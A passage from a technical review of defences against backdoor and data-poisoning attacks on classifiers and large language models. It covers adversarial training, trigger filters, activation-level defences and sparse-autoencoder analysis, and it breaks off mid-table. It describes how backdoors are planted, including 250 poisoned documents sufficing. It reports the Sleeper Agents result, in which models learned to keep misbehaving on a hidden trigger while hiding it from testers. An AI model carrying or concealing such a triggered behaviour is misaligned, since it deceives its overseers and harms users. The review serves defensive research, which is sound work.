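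DPoE seems to contradict moderate fitting even more directly, because it uses a low-capacity model to learn the trigger, while moderate fitting reduces capacity to stop the model from learning it. Both can work because they restrict different things. DPoE's trigger-only model lacks BERT's upper layers, so it is poor at judging opinions and learns a simple trigger most easily. Moderate fitting keeps the whole pre-trained network and limits only how much it changes. A small change is enough to use what the network already represents about opinions, but may not be enough to learn a new rule for "cf".

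DPoE therefore requires the shallow model to become more confident about the trigger than about the content of the text, but not to learn the trigger first. This is plausible for a rare word and less so for a sentence structure, and the plain product of experts did leave a much higher ASR for the syntactic trigger than for rare words. Style triggers may be harder still, but Liu and colleagues did not test them. Trapping and Removing describes the same risk for complex triggers in images. If the side branch fails to learn the trigger early, the more capable main network may learn it instead.

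In general, the results of all these defences depend on how intensely the model was trained on the backdoor.

### Only the strongest cue?

None of these papers measures how much a model relies on a natural cue before and after the defence, but the way each method works gives some idea of what the result would be.

The z-score filter can flag natural cues as well as planted ones. In the dataset of 10,000 reviews, "cf" appears in 100 and "film" in 5,000, and 70% of the reviews with "film" are positive. "Film" scores 28 and "cf" scores 10, so a filter strict enough to catch the trigger would also catch "film". If the filter deleted all 3,500 positive reviews with "film", the word would remain only in negative reviews, and the model would learn the opposite shortcut. Deleting 2,000 of them would balance the word between the labels, but the filter has no step that does this or checks which correlations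 remain after a deletion.

He et al. suggest that removing spurious correlations may explain a 0.2-point gain in accuracy on unpoisoned tweets. Repeated runs varied by up to 0.5 points, so chance explains the gain equally well.

Anti-backdoor learning isolates the 1% of examples that the network learns most easily and acts on those. In a heavily poisoned dataset almost all of them are poisoned, so few are examples that the network learned through natural cues. In clean data the method would train against the easiest ordinary examples instead. Li and colleagues think this might reduce overfitting, but they report only that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.7 points.

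Moderate fitting should be the least effective against natural shortcuts, because it keeps common patterns in the data and suppresses rare ones, and the word "film" appears in half of the reviews. The experiment on code models supports this. DeCE, which also limits how closely a model fits its labels, did not weaken the natural triggers on any of the three models.

DPoE has a better chance of affecting cues other than the trigger. If 5% of the data is poisoned, "cf" is absent from the other 95%, where the shallow model can only learn other cues. If it learns "film" there, the main model is less likely to learn it. But the shallow model may equally learn "dull", or may learn only one of two overlapping cues, so that the main model can still learn the other.

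Liu and colleagues trained DPoE on unpoisoned data. They argue that the shallow model then absorbs superficial features, which makes the main model more robust. Their evidence is clean accuracy, which on SST-2 was between 91.4% and 91.8% with DPoE and 91.2% with ordinary training. This shows that the defence doesn't lower accuracy when there is no attack, but not that the main model stopped using shortcuts, because shortcuts also work on a test set from the same source.

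*Securing Code Understanding* suggests that reducing natural backdoors may require less biased data and models that rely more on what a program means. Products of experts are a reasonable candidate for building such models, since researchers had already used them against natural shortcuts.

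## Does training for adversarial robustness protect against backdoors?

Adversarial training is the standard way to make image classifiers rely less on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict a label but that a small change to the image can reverse. If models also learned backdoors because they rely on such features, adversarial training should protect against backdoors too. Most of the tests so far use images, and their results seem to conflict, since adversarial training stops some backdoors almost completely but makes others much stronger.

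### An adversary that can add the trigger

Ordinary training minimises the error on the examples as they stand. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst permitted version of each example:

average over examples of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L( f(x′), y ) ]

Here *f* is the model, L is its error, *y* is the label of the example *x*, and B(x) is the set of altered versions of *x* that the defender permits. For each example, a program searches B(x) for a version that the current model gets badly wrong, then trains the model on that version with the original label. For images, the search usually shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, and repeats this several times while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

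In the toy classifier that adds up word weights, 100 of the 10,000 reviews contain "cf" and are negative but labelled positive. Suppose the adversary may insert "cf" into any review or delete it. While "cf" has a positive weight, the adversary does the most damage by inserting it into the 4,900 clean negative reviews and deleting it from the 100 poisoned ones. The model then trains on 4,900 texts with "cf", all labelled negative, and the weight falls. If the weight fell below zero, the adversary would make the opposite edits, so it settles near zero. The poisoned reviews then act only as 100 negative reviews with wrong labels, which do little harm.

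Training against an adversary that can swap "film" and "movie" has the same effect on a natural cue, because the model can no longer give the two words different weights. In both cases, the protection comes from an edit the defender chose to allow.

### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, explain backdoors in terms of a model's spare capacity. They define the memorisation capacity of a class of models as the largest number *k* of separate sets of inputs, none of which occurs in ordinary data, that the class can label freely. That is, for each of the 2^k ways to label these sets, some model in the class gives those labels and still classifies ordinary data correctly.

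For a backdoor, the relevant set contains the triggered versions of all inputs outside the target class. An attack can succeed by their definition if and only if the model class can label such a set freely for at least one permitted trigger. In the toy classifier, clean data does not determine the weight of any word that never appears in clean reviews. If clean reviews use 25,000 words of a 30,000-word vocabulary, the memorisation capacity is at least 5,000.

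The theorem also gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, which grows with

( VC + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

VC is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex a class of models is, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the probability that the attack as a whole fails. The size of the clean dataset does not appear in the formula, so the poisoned examples an attacker needs can be a tiny share of a large dataset. The formula is of little practical use for estimating how many are needed. For a classifier with 30,000 weights and an ε of 10%, it gives around 300,000 times an unspecified constant, while real attacks have needed only hundreds or thousands of examples.

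Manoj and Blum remark that backdoors can be seen as exploiting spurious or non-robust features, but their theorem covers only inputs that don't occur in ordinary data. It doesn't cover the word "film", which appears in thousands of clean reviews. A model that relies on "film" too heavily is using its capacity badly, which it could do even with no capacity to spare. The theorem also assumes that some model in the class labels all clean data correctly, which is rarely true of opinions in film reviews.

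### A trigger within the limit

A second theorem by Manoj and Blum directly supports adversarial training. It applies when the permitted changes include the trigger and the developer can find the model with the lowest adversarial error. If that error is low, the model resists the permitted changes, including the trigger. If it is high, the developer can tell that something is wrong with the data and reject it. The theorem assumes enough training data for the error in training to reliably predict the error in use, and finding the model with the lowest adversarial error may be computationally infeasible.

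They tried this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a faint X in the top left corner that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the adversary was also limited to 0.3 per pixel. They added the X to images of digits other than 0 and labelled those images "0". The error rates below are for images the adversary had not changed.

| Share of training images poisoned | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
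|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Training error, ordinary training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Training error, adversarial training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Test error, adversarial training | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Across repeat tests with each of the other digits as the target, the highest attack success rate under adversarial training was 6%, for the digit 9 with 30% of the data poisoned.

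Adversarial training protects against the backdoor by preventing the network from fitting the poisoned images. Its training error is always two or three percentage points above the poisoning rate, so the network must be "misclassifying" nearly all of these images, whose labels are false. It cannot fit them because the adversary can add an X to a clean 3, and the network must still classify that image as a 3. Ordinary training fits both the clean and the poisoned images, so its 1% error does not reveal the poisoning.

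MNIST is an easy dataset, and Manoj and Blum trained each network for only two passes through it. They chose it because a network can become fairly robust on its clean images. On harder data, a developer may not know what adversarial error to expect from clean data, and would have trouble telling a poisoned dataset from a difficult one.

### A patch that small changes cannot remove

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found the opposite effect, also on images. In their clean-label attack, they put a small patch in the corner of images that already belonged to the target class. The patch was 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. The poisoned images made up 5% of the training data. The adversary could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST and by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels on the other two datasets.

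| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial examples | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on adversarial examples on all three datasets, as intended, but it also strengthened the backdoor. With only 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 15% to 89%. Even with a single-pixel patch, the ASR rose from 31% to 70%. A training method that mathematically guarantees robustness to small changes also raised the ASR on MNIST, from 36% to 92%.

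Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features that each network uses. An adversarially trained network relies more on features that small changes can't reverse, and a visible patch is one of them. An opaque patch that turns a black pixel white changes it by 255 brightness levels, and an adversary limited to eight levels can undo almost none of that change. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) preferred to describe the result as a consequence of the different features that robust models use.

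Adversarial training may also act like a data augmentation that damages each image's content but leaves the trigger patch visible, making the model more likely to learn the patch. The "label-consistent" attack does this deliberately, adding adversarial changes to the poisoned images so that the network depends on the trigger.

This account may not cover every trigger that Weng and colleagues tried. One trigger removed the blue from a small region of the image, a change people can hardly see, yet its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 still rose from 34% to 72% with adversarial training.

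Adversarial training made one kind of repair more effective. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from a trained network, then trains the network on randomly labelled images that contain the reconstructed trigger. For a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, this lowered the attack success rate from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the attack on the adversarially trained network was clean-label and the attack on the ordinary one was dirty-label. Still, a repair step of this kind is worth adding for a developer who wants adversarial robustness for other reasons.

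### The trigger and the permitted changes

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, by Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), largely explains the conflict. They trained image networks against several kinds of adversary and several kinds of trigger. One adversary changed the brightness of pixels, and another, called spatial, moved pixels slightly, which distorts small shapes. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for a 3 × 3 checkerboard patch and for a faint picture blended into the whole image.

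| Adversary during training | Patch | Blended picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| Brightness | 100% (limit of 12 levels) | 5% (limit of 4 levels) |
| Spatial | 3% | about 80% |
| Both together | 3% | 4% |

(In the last row, the attacker also gave the patched images false labels and poisoned 1% of the data with them instead of 0.5%.)

Training with either adversary alone stops one trigger but fails against the other. Random distortion protects much less well than searching for a distortion that fools the model. At about the same clean accuracy of 84%, the patch trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 45% after training with random pixel movements, compared with 3% after training with the spatial adversary.

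The size of the permitted change also matters. The patch became more effective as the brightness limit rose to 12 levels, as Weng and colleagues had found. At 16 levels, the attack success rate fell almost to zero, but accuracy on clean inputs had dropped to about 70%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding of a trade-off was incomplete.

Most of these results fit the rule that adversarial training protects against triggers that the permitted changes can add, remove or spoil. The X used by Manoj and Blum lay exactly within the adversary's limit. Weng and colleagues used the same limit of 0.3 on MNIST, but their patches were presumably far outside it. The theorem guarantees protection only when the permitted changes include the trigger, but the experiments suggest that smaller changes can be enough. A picture blended in at 10% opacity can change a pixel by up to 25 levels, yet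 an adversary limited to four levels may spoil enough of it to make it unreliable. The rule doesn't explain why a limit of 16 levels stops a patch that a limit of 12 does not, since both are tiny compared with the patch. Perhaps at 16 levels the network had lost so much of its ability to fit the data that it could no longer learn a rare pattern.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can train against both adversaries at once. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average ASR from 97% to 2.4%, but clean accuracy also fell from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, the average ASR fell from 98% to 5.5% and accuracy from 76% to 56%, and one attack still succeeded 23% of the time. Another method, which repairs a trained network with a small set of trusted images, kept 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an average ASR of 7.8%. Anti-backdoor learning, which needs no trusted images and had done well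 in its designers' tests, left an average ASR of 61%.

Gao and colleagues also tried an attack designed with their defence in mind, and its attack success rate was below 3%. This is weak evidence of safety, because the same attack reached at most 49% on ordinary networks, and they suspect that its optimisation problem was too hard to solve.

### How much accuracy does protection cost?

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, argues that some cost is unavoidable. The defence in question penalises the network for being sensitive to its input. Instead of the error L alone, training minimises

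average of L + (κ/2) · average of ‖∇L‖²

where ∇L, the gradient, measures how fast the error changes as the input changes, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. This is close to adversarial training. For a small permitted change of size ε, the worst error is approximately L + ε‖∇L‖. If an image has an error of 0.2 and a gradient of length 3, for example, a change of size 0.1 can raise the error to about 0.5. Both methods reward a network for having small gradients.

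Granziol analyses the penalty in kernel regression, which makes predictions from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. Kernel regression also describes very wide neural networks exactly. In this model, a stronger penalty weakens the poison but always increases the error on the training data. The reason is similar to Manoj and Blum's, since a model that can fit less has less room for a backdoor. But they define spare capacity as what is left after the model has learned the task, whereas the penalty reduces capacity in general. A defence that removed only the spare capacity might not lose any accuracy. Granziol's claim that no defence can eliminate poisoning without such a loss is therefore broader than the proof, which covers one kind of penalty.

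Granziol demonstrated the trade-off in deep image networks by poisoning 2% of the images and training for either 90 or 450 epochs.

| Penalty (κ) | Accuracy, 90 epochs | ASR, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | ASR, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The strongest penalty almost stops the backdoor after 90 epochs, but longer training raises ASR by 64 points and accuracy by four. Granziol reports that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and ASR, and the table partly supports this. At an ASR of 82%, accuracy is 80.9% after 90 epochs and 82.3% after 450, but at an ASR of about 71%, it is about 79% on both schedules. The paper's conclusion that the penalty and ordinary data augmentation together produce networks "immune to data poisoning" is hard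 to reconcile with these figures.

### Using adversarial attacks to find the poison

A defender can also use adversarial attacks as a diagnostic instead of training against them. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran a standard adversarial attack on image networks that already contained a backdoor. For all six backdoors they tried, the attack needed more steps to change the prediction for an image with the trigger than for a clean one. When the prediction for a triggered image changed, it changed to the image's true label in at least 40% of cases.

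The toy classifier makes the second result less surprising. A negative review scores −4, and adding the trigger "cf" raises its score by 9, to +5. The quickest way to change the triggered review's label is to cancel the trigger, which returns the score to −4.

Their defence trains a network on the poisoned data and attacks every training image. It sets aside the 20% that took the most steps to attack, relabels them with the classes the attack produced, and retrains. If accuracy is too low, it tries again with a smaller share, since low accuracy suggests it set aside too many clean images. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by one attack, the ASR stayed low as long as the defence set aside at least 10% of the images. In a clean-label attack, the relabelling might introduce false labels.

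Yin and colleagues avoid adversarial training because it works only against certain triggers and reduces accuracy. They show that adversarial and backdoor attacks interact in a backdoored network. This interaction is useful to a defender, but it does not mean that one defence removes both weaknesses.

### From pixels to words

Adversarial training for text comes in two main forms. Word-level methods replace words with synonyms that the current model handles badly. Embedding-level methods make small changes to the vectors that represent words inside the model. Researchers developed both to improve accuracy or resist attacks like TextFooler, so a defender has to infer their effect on a backdoor from the changes they permit.

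In the toy classifier, an adversary limited to synonyms can swap "film" and "movie" but cannot replace "cf". Training against this adversary makes the weights of "film" and "movie" converge until swapping them has no effect, while the weight of "cf" still rises to +9. Word-level adversarial training could therefore reduce a model's reliance on a natural cue but leave the planted backdoor fully effective, whereas a trigger filter does the reverse.

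Adversarial training might even help the attacker in a clean-label attack, as data augmentation with clumsy synonyms might. This is only a prediction from results on images.

Embedding-level training has a similar gap. A small change to the vector for "movie" doesn't turn it into "cf" or add a word to the sentence. *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, by Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), suggests that word vectors are still a good place to look for a backdoor. They trained only the word vectors of BERT on poisoned data and found that the vectors of trigger words moved much further than the rest. Their defence flags the words whose vectors moved most, replaces the parts of those vectors that changed a lot with values from a blank filler token, and fine-tunes the model on a little clean data. It lowered the ASR of rare-word and inserted-sentence triggers to below 10% on three datasets. It also weakened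 style and syntactic triggers, which seem to depend partly on words such as "when" and "if". The defence targets suspicious words and doesn't use adversarial training. It would probably miss a common trigger word like "film", whose vector may barely move.

To cover inserted triggers, a defender would have to let the adversary insert words. This is feasible for a single word, but finding a whole sentence would require a guided search like trigger inversion, repeated as the model changes. The defender must also stop the adversary from inserting words such as "not", which can change the true label. Covering syntactic and style triggers would require an adversary that rewrites whole sentences without changing their meaning.

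### Training against the wrong prompts

Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known test on large language models, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They trained models to behave badly when the prompt contained a trigger and normally otherwise. They then looked for prompts without the trigger that also produced the bad behaviour, and trained the models to respond well to them. The models stopped misbehaving on these prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, so the training had in effect taught them to distinguish the trigger from imitations.

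Adversarial training that hides a backdoor is worse than a defence that plainly fails, because it removes the only visible sign of a problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves on 99% of prompts with the trigger and on 30% of prompts that resemble it. A tester who does not know the trigger finds only the prompts that resemble it and trains the model on them. The rate of bad behaviour on those prompts falls from 30% to zero, but the rate with the trigger is still 99%.

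The result fits the image experiments, because the search did not produce the trigger and so the model was never trained against it. If the search had found the trigger, training might well have removed the behaviour, so the result doesn't show that adversarial training must fail on language models. But the space of possible prompts is far too large to search completely. Later researchers have had some success by altering a model's internal activations instead of its prompts, so that the adversary doesn't have to guess the trigger's wording.

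## What changes in large language models that generate text?

Most of the defences described so far protect classifiers, which choose from a few labels. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can produce almost any text. An attacker might want it to insert a malicious command into code, insult the user, or answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that older defences do badly on these models because they were built for a small, fixed set of outputs, and because many of them run the model several times on each input, which is slow when every run produces a long answer.

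### No label to protect

RAP, the input filter that adds a special rare word, requires the defender to guess which label the attacker wants and watch its probability, but a model that generates text has no short list of labels to guess from. STRIP would have to compare whole answers, which can differ in wording even when they mean the same thing. The z-score filter counts how often a word occurs with a label. Without labels, the defender would have to choose something else to count, such as refusals, web links or insults, and each choice would cover only one of the attacker's possible goals.

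Filters that look for odd text don't need a label, but they also do badly. Wang and colleagues tested a simple perplexity filter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered questions about everyday social situations. On average across five attacks, the filter caught 89% of triggered inputs but also flagged 53% of clean ones.

The trigger may not be in the user's message, since the backdoors in *The Model Plants the Trigger* respond to the model's own earlier replies. Reese and colleagues say that abstract concepts and the context of a conversation could also be triggers. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful detection method in their programme, but they think large language models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection to be computationally feasible.

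Open-ended output can also help the defender, because a fixed malicious text stands out among varied answers. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same target text, and the model trains on the data three times, it trains on the target text 3,000 times but on each ordinary answer only three times. Wang and colleagues found that a backdoored model writes such a text with abnormally steady confidence. Their detector, ConfGuard, flags an output when the model gives more than ten tokens in a row a probability above 99%. An ordinary answer usually reaches a point where several continuations are plausible, which resets the count. ConfGuard caught nearly all triggered inputs in most tests, with few false alarms. But it needs a fixed target text, so it is unlikely to catch a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, where each answer is different.

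Defences may also depend on how a model generates text. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that start with a fully masked answer and fill in many positions at once. Its defence, UNMASK, hides each word of the prompt in turn to find one that strongly affects the predicted answer but is hard to predict from the rest of the prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered inputs, compared with 54.8% for the best defence adapted from other models. Retraining with the triggers it found lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 1%.

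### A few hundred poisoned documents

Attackers can also poison the web text on which a language model first trains. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on this to date, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

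With 100 poisoned documents the attack was unreliable, but with 250 it worked on models of every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The share the attacker needed therefore fell by a factor of more than 20. This fits Manoj and Blum's theorem, in which the number of poisoned examples does not depend on the size of the clean dataset.

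A filter that looks for triggers making up a noticeable share of the data therefore becomes less useful as datasets grow. Statistical tests of association have a different problem. In a balanced two-class dataset, a trigger found in 250 examples with the same label has a z-score of √250, or about 16, the same as the ordinary word "dull" in the earlier example. The score can be much higher if the target output is rare. Suppose one document in 1,000 turns into gibberish for innocent reasons, but every document with the trigger does. The score is then

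z = √(250 × 0.999 / 0.001) ≈ 500

But the defender can compute this score only after deciding to count gibberish. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal would have to test every phrase against every kind of continuation. Many harmless pairs, such as a company's name and its slogan, would also score highly.

The experiment's target behaviour was easy to measure, and a filter for incoherent text would probably catch documents full of gibberish. The experiment also leaves open whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

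### Changing the model instead of the text

If a defender can't list the possible triggers, they can look for the trigger's effect inside the model. BEEAR, a 2024 method, does this by adversarial training on internal activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. It adds a vector δ to the activations *h* at a middle layer and alternates two steps:

1. Adjust δ so that the model starts to give a harmful answer: minimise L(harmful answer | *h* + δ).
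2. Adjust the model's weights so that it gives a safe answer anyway: minimise L(safe answer | *h* + δ).

Unlike the search in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, this one doesn't have to find the trigger's wording, but δ must resemble the change that the real trigger causes inside the model. The defender must also be able to describe the bad behaviour. One implementation searches for a δ that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure".

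CROW, from 2025, relies on a different assumption, that a trigger disturbs the usual progression of activations from layer to layer. It fine-tunes the model with an extra penalty on large changes of direction between neighbouring layers:

L + α · average over layers of (1 − cos(*h*_ℓ, *h*_(ℓ+1)))

Here L is the ordinary training error, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the activations of two neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity of 0.95, the pair contributes 0.05 to the average, rising to 0.4 if the similarity falls to 0.6. CROW also makes small adversarial changes to the input vectors during training, so that the layers stay consistent when disturbed.

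### Planting a backdoor to remove another

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) use a backdoor of their own to defend against an unknown one. They first measured how each trigger changes a model's activations by subtracting the activations for a prompt without the trigger from those for the same prompt with it, and averaging the differences over 50 prompts. They then compared these averages across triggers in models that had learned to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared.

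In the middle and later layers, the activation changes caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For an inserted word and a literary style, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8. The activations might be similar only because the answers are, so Iwahana and colleagues compared the triggers with an adversarial suffix, a string that makes a model comply without any backdoor. The suffix produced nearly the same answers, but its activation changes were less similar to the triggers' changes than those were to each other. This comparison used only 16 prompts, so it is weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

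The defender first trains the suspect model to answer harmful requests that contain a known dummy trigger, such as "BadMagic", and then trains it to refuse the same requests. If the dummy backdoor and the attacker's backdoor share a mechanism, the refusal training should weaken both. (P2P, by contrast, keeps its harmless trigger in every input.) Each stage needs a few hundred examples, and the whole process took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

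The table gives the ASR for Llama-3.1-8B, with a score for general helpfulness out of 10 in brackets.

| | Random string | Shakespearean style | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.8% (5.3) | 92.9% (5.2) | 77.8% (5.0) |
| Training on refusals only | 57.6% (5.4) | 87.9% (5.4) | 24.2% (5.3) |
| CROW | 75.8% (5.2) | 90.9% (5.3) | 76.8% (4.9) |
| BEEAR | 8.1% (1.6) | 58.6% (4.7) | 16.2% (4.6) |
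| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% (5.4) | 7.1% (5.4) | 2.0% (5.2) |

BEEAR left a low ASR for the random string, but the model's helpfulness collapsed. The dummy backdoor left the lowest ASR for all three triggers and did not reduce helpfulness. Its results were similar for Qwen and Mistral models, although Mistral lost about half a point of helpfulness. The test used 99 prompts and a single run, so an ASR of 1% means one successful attack.

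Training on refusals alone stopped most of the syntactic attacks, so the dummy method may also work by making the model refuse more often. A test on mathematics problems suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The unknown trigger made Llama give wrong answers, reducing its accuracy to 2%. Removing a dummy backdoor with the same goal raised its accuracy to 70.5%, close to its 72% without any trigger.

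The method fails to remove the unknown backdoor when the two backdoors have different goals. In one experiment, the unknown backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, and the dummy made it begin its replies with an insult. Both triggers were inserted strings. Removing the dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's ASR from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and had no effect on Mistral. The defender therefore has to know the attacker's goal, and would need a set of dummies to cover several goals.

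This failure also suggests that the defence does not reduce a model's reliance on surface cues in general. If it did, removing one backdoor should have weakened the other, whatever the two were for. Instead, the defence seems to repair the behaviour that the trigger sets off, such as the switch from refusing to complying. An attacker who knew about the defence might also build a backdoor that changes the activations differently, which Iwahana and colleagues did not test.

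### When is a malicious answer gone?

The ASR is less reliable for generated text than for labels because a malicious answer can take many forms. Suppose a backdoor makes a model begin its replies with "You are stupid", and a defence changes this to "You are a fool". If the ASR is measured by searching for the original phrase, it falls to zero and the defence appears to have worked, although the user still gets an insult. The same could happen if a malicious command is reworded but still does the same damage.

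Many tests judge an output by whether it contains particular text, which can give the wrong result. Wang and colleagues counted an output as backdoored only if it contained the attacker's complete target text. This works for checking whether ConfGuard detects a fixed text, but it would be a poor test of whether a repair had worked. Iwahana and colleagues counted any answer to a harmful request as a successful attack unless it contained keywords that indicate a refusal. Under this rule, an answer that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions could count as safe, while meaningless text could count as a successful attack.

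A better test would compare what the repaired model's answers mean with what a clean model's answers to the same prompts mean. It would also include ordinary requests, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero on harmful requests. Mathematics problems avoid much of the difficulty of comparing meanings because each has a correct answer, however the model words it.

### Separating the effect of the trigger from the effect of poisoning

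In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) ask why defences that work against dirty-label attacks often fail against clean-label ones. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with seven to nine billion parameters on film-review sentences (SST-2), news summaries (AG News) and LLM-LAT, which contains harmful requests. The triggers were a rare word, a phrase and a syntactic style. Together, the models, datasets, triggers and two kinds of labelling gave 54 combinations.

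For each combination, they compared a clean model and a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger in the input. They measured the margin *g*, which is the model's score for the attacker's target minus its score for the correct label. The four conditions are:

| | Clean input | Input with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | CC | CT |
| Poisoned model | PC | PT |

The total shift in the margin, from CC to PT, is the sum of three effects:

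- The trigger effect, *g*(CT) − *g*(CC), is what the trigger does to a clean model.
- The weight effect, *g*(PC) − *g*(CC), is what poisoning does to the model's treatment of clean inputs.
- The interaction, [*g*(PT) − *g*(PC)] − [*g*(CT) − *g*(CC)], is the extra shift that occurs only when a poisoned model receives the trigger.

In the toy classifier that adds up word weights, a negative review scores −4 in the first three conditions. The poisoned model scores it +5 when it contains "cf", so the entire shift of 9 is interaction. By contrast, if both models have learned the same weights for the natural cues "film" and "movie", swapping the words raises both scores by 1.7, which is a pure trigger effect.

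The table gives the shifts for three dirty-label attacks on Gemma with AG News.

| Trigger | Total | Trigger effect | Weight effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 27.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 23.5 (86.6%) |
| Phrase | 18.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 (97.0%) |
| Style | 15.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 (89.1%) |

The interaction accounts for at least 86.6% of the shift in all three attacks. This largely follows from what a backdoor is. If the trigger strongly affected a clean model, the attacker would hardly need to poison it, and if poisoning strongly affected clean inputs, the owner would notice. A successful clean-label backdoor should therefore also show a large interaction. Zeng and colleagues had to look at how the models produce the interaction to explain why defences affect the two kinds of attack differently.

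### Four types of internal feature

They did this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. This helps separate concepts that the model stores in overlapping directions (superposition). The sparse autoencoder for Gemma had 131,000 features.

A feature's contribution to the margin is its activation *z* multiplied by how far its direction in the model's activation space favours the target label over the correct one. Zeng and colleagues selected the roughly 60 features per model whose contributions changed most between CC and PT. They sorted these features into four types by their average activation in the four conditions. The table shows an example of each type.

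| Type | CC | CT | PC | PT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An interaction feature is nearly inactive until a poisoned model receives the trigger. A suppressed feature is active on ordinary inputs and switches off when the backdoor activates, which may remove evidence for the correct label. A weight-modified feature is stronger in the poisoned model, with or without the trigger. Any feature that fits none of these patterns counts as mixed. The mixed feature in the table is active on ordinary inputs and becomes almost twice as active when the backdoor activates.

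Across all models, datasets and triggers, the two kinds of attack had different proportions of each type.

| Type | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | 8.3% | 12.3% |

Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label combinations, and mixed features in all 27 clean-label ones. The toy classifier suggests why. Training on a mislabelled negative review changes the trigger's weight a lot because nothing else in the review supports the label, so the model has to learn something new that overrides the review's content. A genuine positive review already activates the features that favour "positive", and training may link the trigger to those.

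The exact percentages are less trustworthy than the contrast between dirty-label attacks and the others. An interaction feature must be more than twice as active in PT as in any other condition, after a small allowance for noise. Raising this factor should only disqualify features, yet when Zeng and colleagues raised it from 2 to 2.5 for the dirty-label attacks on Llama, the reported share of interaction features rose from 49% to 92%. The published rule can't produce that result from the same set of features. Dirty-label attacks still had more interaction features and fewer mixed ones at every threshold they tried.

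### Defences that stop only one kind of attack

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR, CROW, DeCE (which limits how closely a model fits its labels) and RepGuard (which tries to separate backdoor features from ordinary ones in the model's internal representations). The table gives the average ASR on Llama-3.1-8B over three datasets and three triggers. The last two rows are for their own method, feature clamping.

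| | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.5% | 92.6% |
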